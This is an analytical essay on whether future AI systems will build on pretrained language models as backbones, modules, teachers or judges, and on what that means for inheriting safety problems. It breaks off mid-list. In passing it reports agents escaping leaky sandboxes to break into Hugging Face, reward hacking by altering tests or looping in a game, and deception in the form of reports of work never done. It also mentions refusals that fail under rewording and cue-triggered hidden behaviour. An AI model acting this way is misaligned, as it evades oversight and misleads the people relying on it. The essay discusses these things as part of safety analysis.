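# Successor AI systems that keep language models as components, and what that means for safety

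## The two pictures of what comes after language models

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text in a very large corpus. Today's chatbots and coding agents run on them. Researchers disagree about what will come next. A *successor system* is any future AI system more general or more capable than today's language models, whatever its components. The *clean-slate picture* is that a new kind of AI will replace language models, and its designers can settle safety questions from the start. The other picture is that successors will be *hybrids*, systems that combine a language model with one or more of a world model, search and reinforcement learning.

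The disagreement matters because nobody yet knows how to make a language model behave well in every situation. That problem may disappear if the clean-slate picture is right and new systems replace language models, but it may persist in later systems if developers keep building around the same networks.

### The clean-slate picture

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of starting again. In a Paris talk in February 2025, transcribed in the blog post *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network, usually on examples of the behaviour its developers want. LeCun has since founded a company, AMI Labs, whose business plan rests on his forecast. It promises a "new breed" of AI and holds that real intelligence "does not start in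 language". It had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026, according to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026).

He wants to replace fine-tuning with *safety by construction*, meaning safety that follows from how a system is built rather than from training it to behave well. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he described systems that pursue a given objective and can produce only actions that respect built-in guardrails. He compared the work ahead to the decades of engineering that made jet engines reliable. He also granted that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". This matters because a system that cannot break its guardrails can still be unsafe if they are poorly chosen.

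LeCun expects to have time to work on the guardrails, because he thinks machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they reach ours. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, doubts that a new paradigm would allow so much time. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer (the network design behind language models) and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of them scaling up. The large computers now exist, so a laboratory that believed in a new design could quickly train it at full size. Alexander's argument suggests that designers might have to get the guardrails right early, with few small and harmless versions to practise on, but it is not an objection to the idea of safety by construction.

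### How developers train a language model

Training has two stages. In *pretraining*, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.5, the position adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, helpfulness or harm. The result is a *pretrained language model*, a network that can continue a proof or a threatening letter with equal fluency.

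*Post-training* turns this network into a usable assistant. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and a senior Google executive, describes the main methods. In one, experts write good answers and developers train the network to imitate them. In another, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the network produces many answers, people rate them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. When the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it, so no human rating is needed.

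Developers who train a model this way often penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. They usually measure the distance with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A large penalty keeps the finished assistant close to the pretrained model, including its good and bad tendencies.

LeCun objects to training models to imitate expert answers because the possible questions are endless. Developers can cover the common ones, but on the long tail of others, a model that had seemed clever may produce nonsense. His objection is about competence, but the same reasoning applies, with more at stake, to training a model to decline dangerous requests, since a person who wants the dangerous answer can search for a wording that the training examples missed.

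### What a world model, search and reinforcement learning add

A *world model* predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and a proposed action: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A system with a world model can apply it repeatedly to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then choose the sequence that ends nearest its goal. In an April 2026 lecture, Yann LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

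LeCun's own design, the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts abstract representations instead of words or pixels because much of the physical world is unpredictable in detail. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives LeCun's example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but not exactly which way. A network that has to forecast every pixel of the next video frame wastes effort on the direction of the fall, while a JEPA can ignore the direction and predict only that the pen will fall.

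*Search* means generating many candidate actions or answers, scoring them and keeping the best. It is difficult because there can be so many candidates. A game with 30 legal moves at every turn has 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, but a program that follows only the three most promising moves at each turn has to examine just 81. So a search needs something to propose good candidates and something to score them. A language model can propose them and, with suitable training, score them too.

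*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. In chess, the reward comes only when the game ends, so the training method has to divide the credit among the earlier moves. For a coding agent, the reward might be 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning pushes a network towards whatever output scores well, including output that no person would have written, whereas pretraining teaches it what text usually looks like.

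### The hybrid picture and four routes of inheritance

Several research groups would keep the language model and add what it lacks. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) propose "restructuring or augmenting" language models with a layered world model and separate networks that choose actions. They want to separate prediction from action because they think a network that produces both in one stream of tokens mixes up what is true with what to do. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general move from single algorithms to systems that combine world models, agentic reasoning, safety layers and human feedback.

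A language model can enter such a system in more than one way, each called a *route of inheritance*, and the route affects what the model can pass on.

The language model may supply the *starting weights* for a new system. Developers copy the pretrained network and train the copy further for a new purpose. A clear example from robotics is the *vision-language-action model*, a robot controller that turns images and instructions into movements. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) notes that several of these controllers are built on pretrained language models, which serve as a "foundational scaffold". Engineers call a pretrained network used this way the *backbone*.

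The language model may be a *working module*, one of several parts that run inside the finished system. HYBRID-WM, the system in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026), keeps a language model to reason and plan, and adds a small learned world model that predicts what each action would lead to. Developers can in principle replace a module of this kind, which they cannot do with starting weights.

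A language model may act as a *teacher* that supplies training data. Suppose a company has a large language model write 100,000 worked solutions to engineering problems, then trains a new network on them. The new network may have a quite different design and does not contain the old model, but the data it trains on contains the old model's problem-solving habits, good or bad.

A language model may instead act as a *judge* that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning. For example, it might read the log of a household robot's afternoon and score it from 1 to 10. Here too, the finished robot need not contain a language model. But if the judge regularly gives high scores to confident reports of work that the robot never did, training will favour robots that produce such reports.

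Someone inspecting a successor's parts would therefore find a language model used as a working module and, if they knew some of the system's history, one used as a backbone. But they could miss one used as a teacher or a judge.

### The argument for inherited problems

Five alignment problems familiar from current language models are relevant here. Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding agent alters the tests instead of fixing the program. Refusals are unreliable when a model declines a dangerous request in one wording but complies with it in another. A hidden behaviour does not show up in ordinary testing and appears only in response to a particular cue. Deception here means output that leads people to believe something false about what a system has done or will do. Reasoning is opaque when people cannot reliably tell why a model acted from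 either its weights or its written explanation. *AI and World Models* (2026) attributes the risks of language models and agents in general to the fact that their creators do not understand them.

The case against a fresh start can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Successor systems will contain pretrained language models, or will owe their training to them.
2. Language models bring their faults into the systems that developers build with them.
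3. Language models occupy the positions that determine whether the whole system is safe: they interpret instructions, choose actions or judge results.

Therefore developers will be able to design little of a successor's safety from scratch.

Different evidence bears on each step. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether successors will contain language models. One is researchers' forecasts, which take little effort to make and often come from people with a stake in the answer. The other is the record of what existing systems reuse, which shows what builders do when they have to make something work. Neither is enough unless we also look at earlier AI systems whose makers began with an inherited part and later removed it. If that happened often, we might learn little about later successors from the fact that the first ones contain a language model.

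Theory and experiment can both help determine whether a language model's faults carry over to a system built on it. Theory can set bounds on how far search or reinforcement learning moves a system from its starting point. Experimenters can take a language model with a known fault, build a system on it and check whether the fault is still there. Some faults may not carry over. Rao and colleagues blame reward hacking during reinforcement learning partly on the lack of a world model grounded in experience. If they are right, a hybrid would supply that world model and be safer than the language model inside it. They offer this as a diagnosis and a proposal, and have not built the full system and measured the change.

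The behaviour of deployed agents bears most directly on the claim about position, but people already disagree about how to interpret it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports LeCun's view that the agents did what their instructions asked and that the fault lay with "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold them. He argued similarly in Seoul on 12 October that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). On this reading, safety depends mainly on the structure around the language model, which engineers can design afresh. The counterargument is that how strong a sandbox must be depends on what the agent inside it will try, which the language model largely determines.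 Designs that aim at safety by construction provide a second kind of evidence, because we can check where, if anywhere, they use a language model.

### What counts as a hybrid

The claim that successors will contain language models also has a weakness, because it may be true by definition. In their conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun calls these "no longer pure LLMs", and they are hybrids by the definition given earlier because they use search. But any chatbot trained with RLHF is also a hybrid by that definition, because it combines a pretrained model with reinforcement learning. Rao and colleagues, who say that language models do not act in the formal sense, acknowledge the difficulty too. They allow that each generated token can be treated as a kind of action, and that today's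 models arguably already train by agent-like methods.

The clean-slate picture can be confirmed just as easily. When an interviewer asked LeCun in July 2025 whether language models would never reach human intelligence, he answered that something would, and that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If a change of name is enough, almost any successor will confirm his forecast. Both sides could then claim the same machine as a victory, and they would disagree only about what to call it.

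The claim has two versions. The *weak version* is that a pretrained language model will enter successor systems by at least one of the four routes. The *strong version* is that successors will depend on pretrained language models to plan and choose actions, whether at runtime or through their training, and that this dependence will last as successors become more capable than today's agents.

LeCun accepts something close to the weak version. He said in July 2025 that language models "will still have a role to play" because they are good at turning thoughts into language, and he told Gamble that language would be an interface to "a system that thinks". Along similar lines, his former colleagues at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a JEPA video model, on more than a million hours of video and joined it to a language model so that it could answer questions about what a video shows.

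He rejects the strong version, and V-JEPA 2 gives him an example. Its team trained a variant for robot planning on less than 62 hours of robot video. The variant moved robot arms to pick up and place objects in two laboratories, using images as goals and no reward training for the task. The abstract describes no language model in that planning loop. HYBRID-WM supports the opposite view, concluding that learned world models are better at supporting a language model's planning than at replacing it. Both are small demonstrations. Moving objects on a table needs little of the general knowledge that a language model provides, and HYBRID-WM was designed around a language agent, so it was unlikely to show how well planning works without one.

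The weak version still carries risks, because a model that only translates between people and a planner can misstate an instruction to the planner or misreport the planner's actions to people. But the system's designers know where the model sits and can check what passes through it, and the planner and guardrails behind it can be new. The conclusion that little can be designed from scratch depends on the strong version. A count of systems that contain a language model, however high, supports only the weak version. Evidence for the strong version must show what a system loses when its makers remove the language model, and whether they have managed to do without it as the system improved.

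## What researchers expect successors to contain

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has made one of the most confident forecasts in favour of hybrids. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him whether poor memory was an inherent limit of language models. Hassabis replied that researchers probably need one or two more big breakthroughs to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with every human cognitive ability. He expects AGI in five to ten years. He was sure that it would need large foundation models as "the key component", and left open only whether it would need anything else.

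A *foundation model* is a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Language models are the best-known kind, but a network pretrained on video can be one too. LeCun told Gamble that AMI Labs builds "generic foundation models" of its own, so the term alone doesn't distinguish his view from Hassabis's. But Hassabis was answering a question about language models, and he named LeCun when rejecting his view of them. Hassabis probably means descendants of Gemini, Google's main model, which already handles images and video as well as text.

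Hassabis would add the missing abilities, which include learning continuously after training, remembering only what matters and planning far ahead. He thinks a world model is essential for planning, and he wants to combine foundation models with learning methods that DeepMind developed for games. He also cited hybrids that DeepMind has already built. The Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold contain no language model, so they are better evidence for hybrids in general than for his claim about foundation models. AlphaEvolve is a closer precedent because it combines language models with an evolutionary method, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best.

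### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has warned that the industry is heading towards a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). Brown University reports that in his April 2026 lecture, he said companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and called that assumption "complete BS".

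Besides the missing world model, LeCun objects that the method behind language models doesn't carry over to video. He argues that a network can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame (LeCun and Manyika). In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable. But he said that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these remarks in *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*.

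The evidence on whether language models lack a world model is mixed. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of rival approaches by the news site Transformer, describes two relevant experiments. In 2022 researchers trained a small text predictor on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained networks to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, then found that the networks' internal maps contained many impossible routes. Learning to predict sequences can evidently produce something like a world model, but not always one reliable enough for planning.

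Even if all of LeCun's reasons are correct, they mainly show that a language model needs other components alongside it. Raw video requires a different kind of predictor, and planning requires a world model, but a developer could add both and keep the language model. LeCun also claims that once a system has a good planner, the language model will have little to do except talk. Whether he is right depends on how much of the knowledge a planner needs is easier to get from text than from video, and his arguments about pixels don't settle that.

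### Byrnes and the brain's learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a learning algorithm like the human brain's to displace language models. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), whatever developers add to them.

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it begins almost blank and learns everything from vision to mathematics by much the same procedure. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people whose brains share this one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has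 discovered yet.

Byrnes argues that language models get their power from imitating what people have written. Imitation brings them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go far beyond it. He imagines sealing millions of people in a box for thousands of years with no outside information. They would invent languages, sciences and industries, as our ancestors did. He thinks millions of language models in the same box would not, because they would have to keep their new ideas in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once. Developers could keep training the models on their own output, but Byrnes expects that the models would then learn their own mistakes and grow more confident in them.

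The brain is good evidence that some other algorithm could do the job, but little evidence about whether language models can do it too, since different designs can achieve the same result, as birds and aeroplanes do in flying. Byrnes bases his doubts about language models on the sealed box, which nobody can test, and on his pessimism about continued training, which developers are working hard to prove wrong. In early 2026 he conceded that language models could do more than he would have guessed, though he attributed their success at coding to the enormous amount of code in their training data.

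Other researchers have replied that even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, developers may well combine it with language models. They argue that developers will have a weak version of the new method before a strong one, and that the weak version will be most useful when combined with whatever already works. They add that nearly every training method leaves room for some imitation of human data, which developers will use because it gives them results sooner.

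Byrnes doubts that adding imitation learning to a brain-like algorithm would help. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, whereas a language model trained on the same sentence becomes more likely to produce it in that context. Byrnes thinks this habit would interfere with Alice's learning if it were added to her brain. He accepts that she benefits from being able to predict what Bob would say. His critics see little difference between imitating people and predicting them, because data from people helps the learner either way. They also point out that developers could use imitation data without feeding it directly into a brain-like algorithm.

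How long the new method stays weak may matter more than who is right about Alice. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could train on something like a single gaming graphics card. He also guesses that researchers would need at most 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, which might take them no more than two years. If so, developers would have little time or reason to build hybrids. If the new method instead spends five years being good at some things and poor at others, a company with a working language model would seem to have little reason to leave it out.

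He agrees with LeCun that something new will replace language models, but he expects the replacement to be harder to make safe, which is why he already studies what rewards such a system should have. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, has a similar worry. He told Transformer that networks trained on a vast sample of human writing pick up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust, and that by building these first we may have "dodged a bullet". On this view, a successor without a language model would lose those values along with the model's faults.

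Language models might also shape a successor without entering it by any of the four routes. Some researchers expect language models to become good enough at research to discover the next paradigm. Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon, and Byrnes expects them to remain research tools, like the software libraries scientists already use. But if a language model wrote most of the code for a quite different system, inspectors would have to check whether the model had made mistakes or hidden anything in that code, even though the finished system contained no language model and had never learned from one.

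### Language models with parts added

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, also bases his argument on the brain but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He spent 23 years in a laboratory that built neural-network models of how people think. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking control from humanity will be a language model with added faculties. These include memory that lasts from one task to the next and executive function, the ability to hold on to a goal, break it into steps and return to it after an interruption. They also include metacognition, which lets a system notice that it is unsure or has made a mistake.

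Herd thinks language models already resemble the parts of the cortex that handle language, and that their step-by-step reasoning resembles the way a brain strings thoughts together. Other brain systems supply what the models lack, and developers have strong commercial reasons to build substitutes for those systems. Coding agents already keep notes and lists of subgoals. In 2023, Herd expected that developers could turn language models into capable agents by adding software for memory and planning. He now says he was largely wrong about how fast and in what order this would happen, but right that step-by-step reasoning would become a main focus. He also accepts that a system of the kind Byrnes describes could overtake the one he expects.

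Herd and Byrnes disagree about whether developers can add the missing piece to a language model. Lasting memory would be a good test. Suppose a company gives a language model a way to keep learning for a year in one job, such as running a chemistry laboratory. Herd's forecast will look much better if the model builds on its own discoveries and is still improving in the twelfth month, while Byrnes's will look much better if the model accumulates confident errors.

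Roman Leventov has made a broader forecast that AGI would combine about five types of network building block, a few dozen conventional algorithms to direct them, and one or two dozen tools such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. Each type of block has different strengths. The transformer is good at working with its current input, while the selective state-space model, a newer type, is better at retaining information over long stretches. Networks that mix the two have outperformed networks made of either alone. Leventov also expects transformers to remain in use because engineers have invested so much in chips, software and expertise for them. He thinks companies might choose a mixture of familiar parts even if it were ten times less efficient than the ideal design.

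This forecast supports the hybrid picture less than it seems to, because a transformer need not be a language model. Developers can train one to predict video or control a robot without using any text. Leventov notes that transformers don't have to learn by predicting the next token. If his forecast comes true, future systems may contain transformers but none of the weights, data or judgements of a pretrained language model.

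Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, does want to keep the language model. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million to combine language models with symbolic procedures, which manipulate explicit concepts according to rules. Cao compares a language model to a net that more data can make denser but that will always have holes, and he thinks the symbolic part will let a system form concepts that it never met in training. The company says its system demonstrated this by designing a strong, light and flexible sheet for 3D printing, with a structure like the scales of a butterfly's wing. A reporter at Transformer and her editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model, and got designs that looked similar to their untrained eyes. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the demonstration is weak evidence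 of what the symbolic part added. A fair test would run the system with and without the symbolic part on problems that nobody has written about.

### How recent is the common ancestor?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would require, without choosing between these forecasts. In his family tree of discoveries, neural networks date from the 1950s, the multi-layer version from 1967, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the transformer from 2017. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun expects the first AGIs to use deep learning without being language models, so on his account AGIs and language models would share an ancestor only about sixteen years old. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep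 learning with something else.

Alexander then estimates how long we might wait for the next discovery of the same size. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. One way to write it, which gives the numbers he reports, is

P(wait > t) = T / (T + t),

where T is the number of years since the last such discovery and t is the number of further years. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of waiting more than nine years for its equal. For t = 3 the formula gives 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the next one arrives within three years. A discovery as large as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within about five.

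We can test the rule on Alexander's own list. In 2009 the latest landmark, the multi-layer network, was 42 years old, so the rule would have given a 1 in 43 chance (about 2%) of another within a year. Deep learning arrived in 2010. One surprise doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but six landmarks are far too few to show that it works, and the result depends on which discoveries we include. Alexander needs much less precision for his practical point, which is that people who say AGI requires a new paradigm can't conclude that it must be decades away.

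A more serious limitation of the tree as evidence about inheritance is that it traces methods, not trained networks. A JEPA and a language model can both descend from deep learning without any weights, data or reward passing from one to the other. So AGI could share a very recent ancestor with language models and still not inherit from them by any of the four routes.

Successors without language models could still share some of their problems if they use the same methods. People struggle to explain the behaviour of any large neural network from its weights, whatever its training data. Reward hacking can also occur without a language model. In OpenAI's early days, according to Transformer, researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to race boats in a video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead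 of finishing the race. Other problems, such as refusals that fail when someone rewords a request, are specific to systems that take requests in words. Abandoning language models might therefore remove some of today's problems but not others. To avoid the rest, designers would have to abandon the older methods too, or find a structure that stays safe despite them.

Google and OpenAI seem to be looking for new architectures before scaling, the practice of training bigger networks on more data, stops working. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google pursues both scaling and "blue sky ideas for new architectures" with maximum force. Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. These efforts seem to contradict Alexander's other prediction, that the large laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works,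 though it is unclear how much computing power the companies will commit to them.

If scaling stalls, Alexander expects a few months of confusion before a new paradigm continues from where language models stopped. He doesn't explain how it would start at that level. A network trained from scratch would first have to learn what language models already know. Developers could avoid much of that training by using a language model as starting weights, a module or a teacher, so the smooth transition he predicts is easier to imagine with a hybrid. It would also be possible without one if the new method learned as efficiently as Byrnes expects.

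### What the AAAI survey measured

The most widely quoted survey on the subject accompanied a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). AAAI convened 24 experienced researchers for the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 53% in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, while 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The sample therefore leaned heavily towards academics, who see less of the unpublished work inside the large laboratories but also have less of a financial stake in the answer.

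Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder's headline describes this as doubt about language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. The answers are at least eighteen months old, and some respondents may have changed their minds after seeing newer coding agents.

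We also can't tell from the figure what respondents expected successors to contain. They would answer "unlikely" whether they expected developers to add memory and a world model to a language model or to discard the language model. The forecasters above gave much the same answer, but their views differed widely.

| Forecaster | Is scaling enough? | What a successor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Probably not | Large foundation models, as the key component |
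| LeCun | No | A language model, as an interface to a separate planner |
| Byrnes | No | No language model |
| Herd | Probably not | A language model at the centre |
| Leventov | Expects a mixture of components | Transformer blocks |
| Cao | No | A language model joined to symbolic procedures |

Hassabis comes closest to the opposing view. In a later interview quoted by Transformer, he gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. LeCun's words can be ambiguous too. Before he left Meta, he said that we won't reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", and Herd or Cao could have said the same. A more useful survey would ask whether the first AGI will contain a pretrained language model or learn from one, and whether its makers could remove the language model.

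### Interests, plans and money

Nearly all these forecasters have something to gain from being believed. Hassabis's company sells Gemini, while LeCun's raised over a billion dollars by promising a different kind of AI. Byrnes and Herd have built research programmes around the kinds of AI they expect, and their work matters most if they are right. These interests are a reason to examine their arguments closely, but they exist on every side of the debate, and some forecasters held their views before they stood to gain from them. LeCun had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before language models took off, so he didn't invent his opinion to raise money.

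Hassabis's statement differs from the others because he can help make it true. He runs a large laboratory, so when he says that AGI will need foundation models, he is also describing what his laboratory will build. His forecast is good evidence about what Google will try first, but much weaker evidence about whether a system without a language model could work, because a laboratory that never seriously tries to build such a system won't learn whether it works.

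Large investments in alternatives to language models show that wealthy people consider a break with language models possible, but little more than that. World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion this year for world models, and David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for a company that relies on reinforcement learning without human data. Investors can back a company that they expect to fail. If they think it has a 5% chance of becoming a hundred times more valuable and a 95% chance of becoming worthless, they can still expect to make five times their money on average.

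LeCun predicts that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. Recognition alone would be weak evidence of a shift. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, and a company can do that without removing a language model from any of its products. It would be much stronger evidence if, by early 2027, a leading developer released a general-purpose agent that contained no pretrained language model and was trained without one.

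## What existing systems reuse

One of LeCun's own systems contains parts of two language models. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, describes a system that answers questions about videos. The system is a JEPA, so it predicts an abstract representation of the answer instead of writing the answer token by token.

If someone asks what will happen when they flip a light switch down, it is correct to say that the lamp will turn off or that the room will go dark. The two answers may share no words, so a model that predicts tokens has to learn them as separate targets. VL-JEPA converts each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so the system only has to predict a list close to the right one. A small decoder turns the prediction into text when someone wants to read it.

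Three networks do this work during training. A video encoder, taken from V-JEPA 2, turns the frames into representations. A predictor combines these with the question and predicts the representation of the answer. A text encoder turns the correct answer into the representation that the predictor should produce. The video encoder learned from video alone, but the other two began as language models. The predictor started as the last eight layers of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model, and it also uses Llama's tokenizer and word embeddings. The text encoder started as EmbeddingGemma-300M, which Google derived from Gemma 3. Both are examples of the starting-weights route. VL-JEPA also used other models as teachers by learning from captions they had generated for instructional videos.

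Chen and colleagues tested how much the Llama weights mattered by starting the predictor from random weights instead. Accuracy fell from 42.5% to 40.6% at answering questions, but rose by 0.8 points at classifying videos and 0.2 points at retrieving them. Differences this small could be noise, and the test runs used only about 5 million examples, while the finished system was trained on more than 3 billion. Starting weights usually matter less as training goes on, so the finished system may depend on Llama even less than the short runs suggest. The text encoder's dependence on pretraining is harder to judge. The researchers tried several other encoders, some of which did much better at classification, but all of them were already pretrained.

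VL-JEPA outperformed an ordinary vision-language model that used the same video encoder and data. After 15 million examples, the correct label was among VL-JEPA's top five guesses 41.0% of the time, against 27.2% for the ordinary model. Both models started from Llama, so the result favours predicting representations over predicting tokens but doesn't show whether to discard the language model.

VL-JEPA therefore supports the weak version of the hybrid claim but offers little support for the strong version, because it doesn't plan or choose actions. The closest it comes to either is a test in which it sees a scene before and after a change and picks which of four video clips shows the action that caused the change. It scored 65.7% with 1.6 billion parameters, while the best vision-language model in the comparison scored 57.0% with 72 billion.

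### Proofs and programs

Language models play a more active part in systems that search for mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous steps. Its developers pretrained a network on code and mathematical text, then trained it further on human-written Lean proofs.

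AlphaProof's network proposes possible next steps in a proof and estimates how close each one comes to a finished proof. Lean works out exactly what would remain to be proved after each step. The search spends most of its time on the promising branches, and reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to propose steps like those that led to complete proofs. DeepMind adapted this method from AlphaZero, a descendant of AlphaGo.

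Lean problems were scarce, so DeepMind fine-tuned a second language model, a version of Gemini, to translate mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. This gave AlphaProof tens of millions of problems to train on. Translation errors did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still train on a problem whose meaning had changed.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini as a component. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve shows Gemini some of the best candidates so far and asks for changes. It then runs and scores the altered programs and stores the good ones for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the earlier method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve did worse when the developers used only a small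 language model to propose changes.

In both systems, a language model proposes solutions and a conventional program checks them. Lean rejects a false proof, however persuasive it is. This protection requires an exact definition of success, which is possible to write for a theorem but much harder for an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen without breaking anything". Even with AlphaEvolve, a scoring program that measured speed but not correctness would reward fast, wrong programs.

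### Robot controllers

Robot builders mostly use language models as starting weights. In 2024 Physical Intelligence built its controller π0 on PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, and added a network of about 300 million parameters to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in the series as a steerable "robotic foundation model" with emergent capabilities, meaning abilities it was not specifically trained for.

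NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a controller for humanoid robots, is divided similarly. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a backbone takes in the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. A second network, the action head, then refines a rough sequence of movements step by step until it is smooth enough to carry out. The backbone includes SmolLM2, a small open language model. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a later version, GR00T 1.7, from July 2026.

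Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, runs a backbone derived from Gemini in a data centre. A small decoder on the robot turns the backbone's output into movements fast enough to keep up with a moving object.

NVIDIA also has a world model, Cosmos, but uses it mainly to prepare robots before they are deployed. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes how Cosmos generates videos of rare events and varied scenes to supplement a conventional physics simulator. The finished controller doesn't have to run Cosmos before each movement. A company can therefore have both a language-based controller and a world model without combining them into a planner.

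Researchers turned to pretrained networks because early agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings they had trained in. *SIMA 2* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes this change. Researchers first gave agents pretrained vision networks, then pretrained representations of words and sentences, and finally began to build the whole agent from a pretrained model. They reused more at each stage because pretraining helped agents handle unfamiliar objects and instructions.

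The backbone model in π0 or GR00T N1 is harder to replace than the Gemini model in AlphaEvolve. An engineer can switch AlphaEvolve to another model in an afternoon, but the action network in π0 or GR00T N1 is trained to use the internal activations of one particular backbone, so replacing that backbone means training the controller again.

### SIMA 2 and its generated worlds

SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games using screen images, a keyboard and a mouse, uses language models by all four routes. The SIMA Team started with the weights of Gemini Flash-Lite, the smaller and faster of the two Gemini models it used, and trained them mostly on recordings of people playing. Players rarely write down what they are thinking, so the team used the larger Gemini Pro as a teacher to add reasoning and dialogue to some recordings. In one set-up, Gemini Pro also runs alongside the finished agent as a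 working module that processes recent video, keeps a written summary and gives the agent its next instruction. Gemini also serves as a judge when the agent trains on its own experience.

Some of that experience came from Genie 3, a world model that generates an explorable scene from a written description or an image. The training loop works as follows:

1. Genie 3 generates a street scene, and the agent receives a task, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop.
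2. The agent looks at the latest frames and proposes an action.
3. Genie 3 predicts how the scene would look after that action and draws the next frame.
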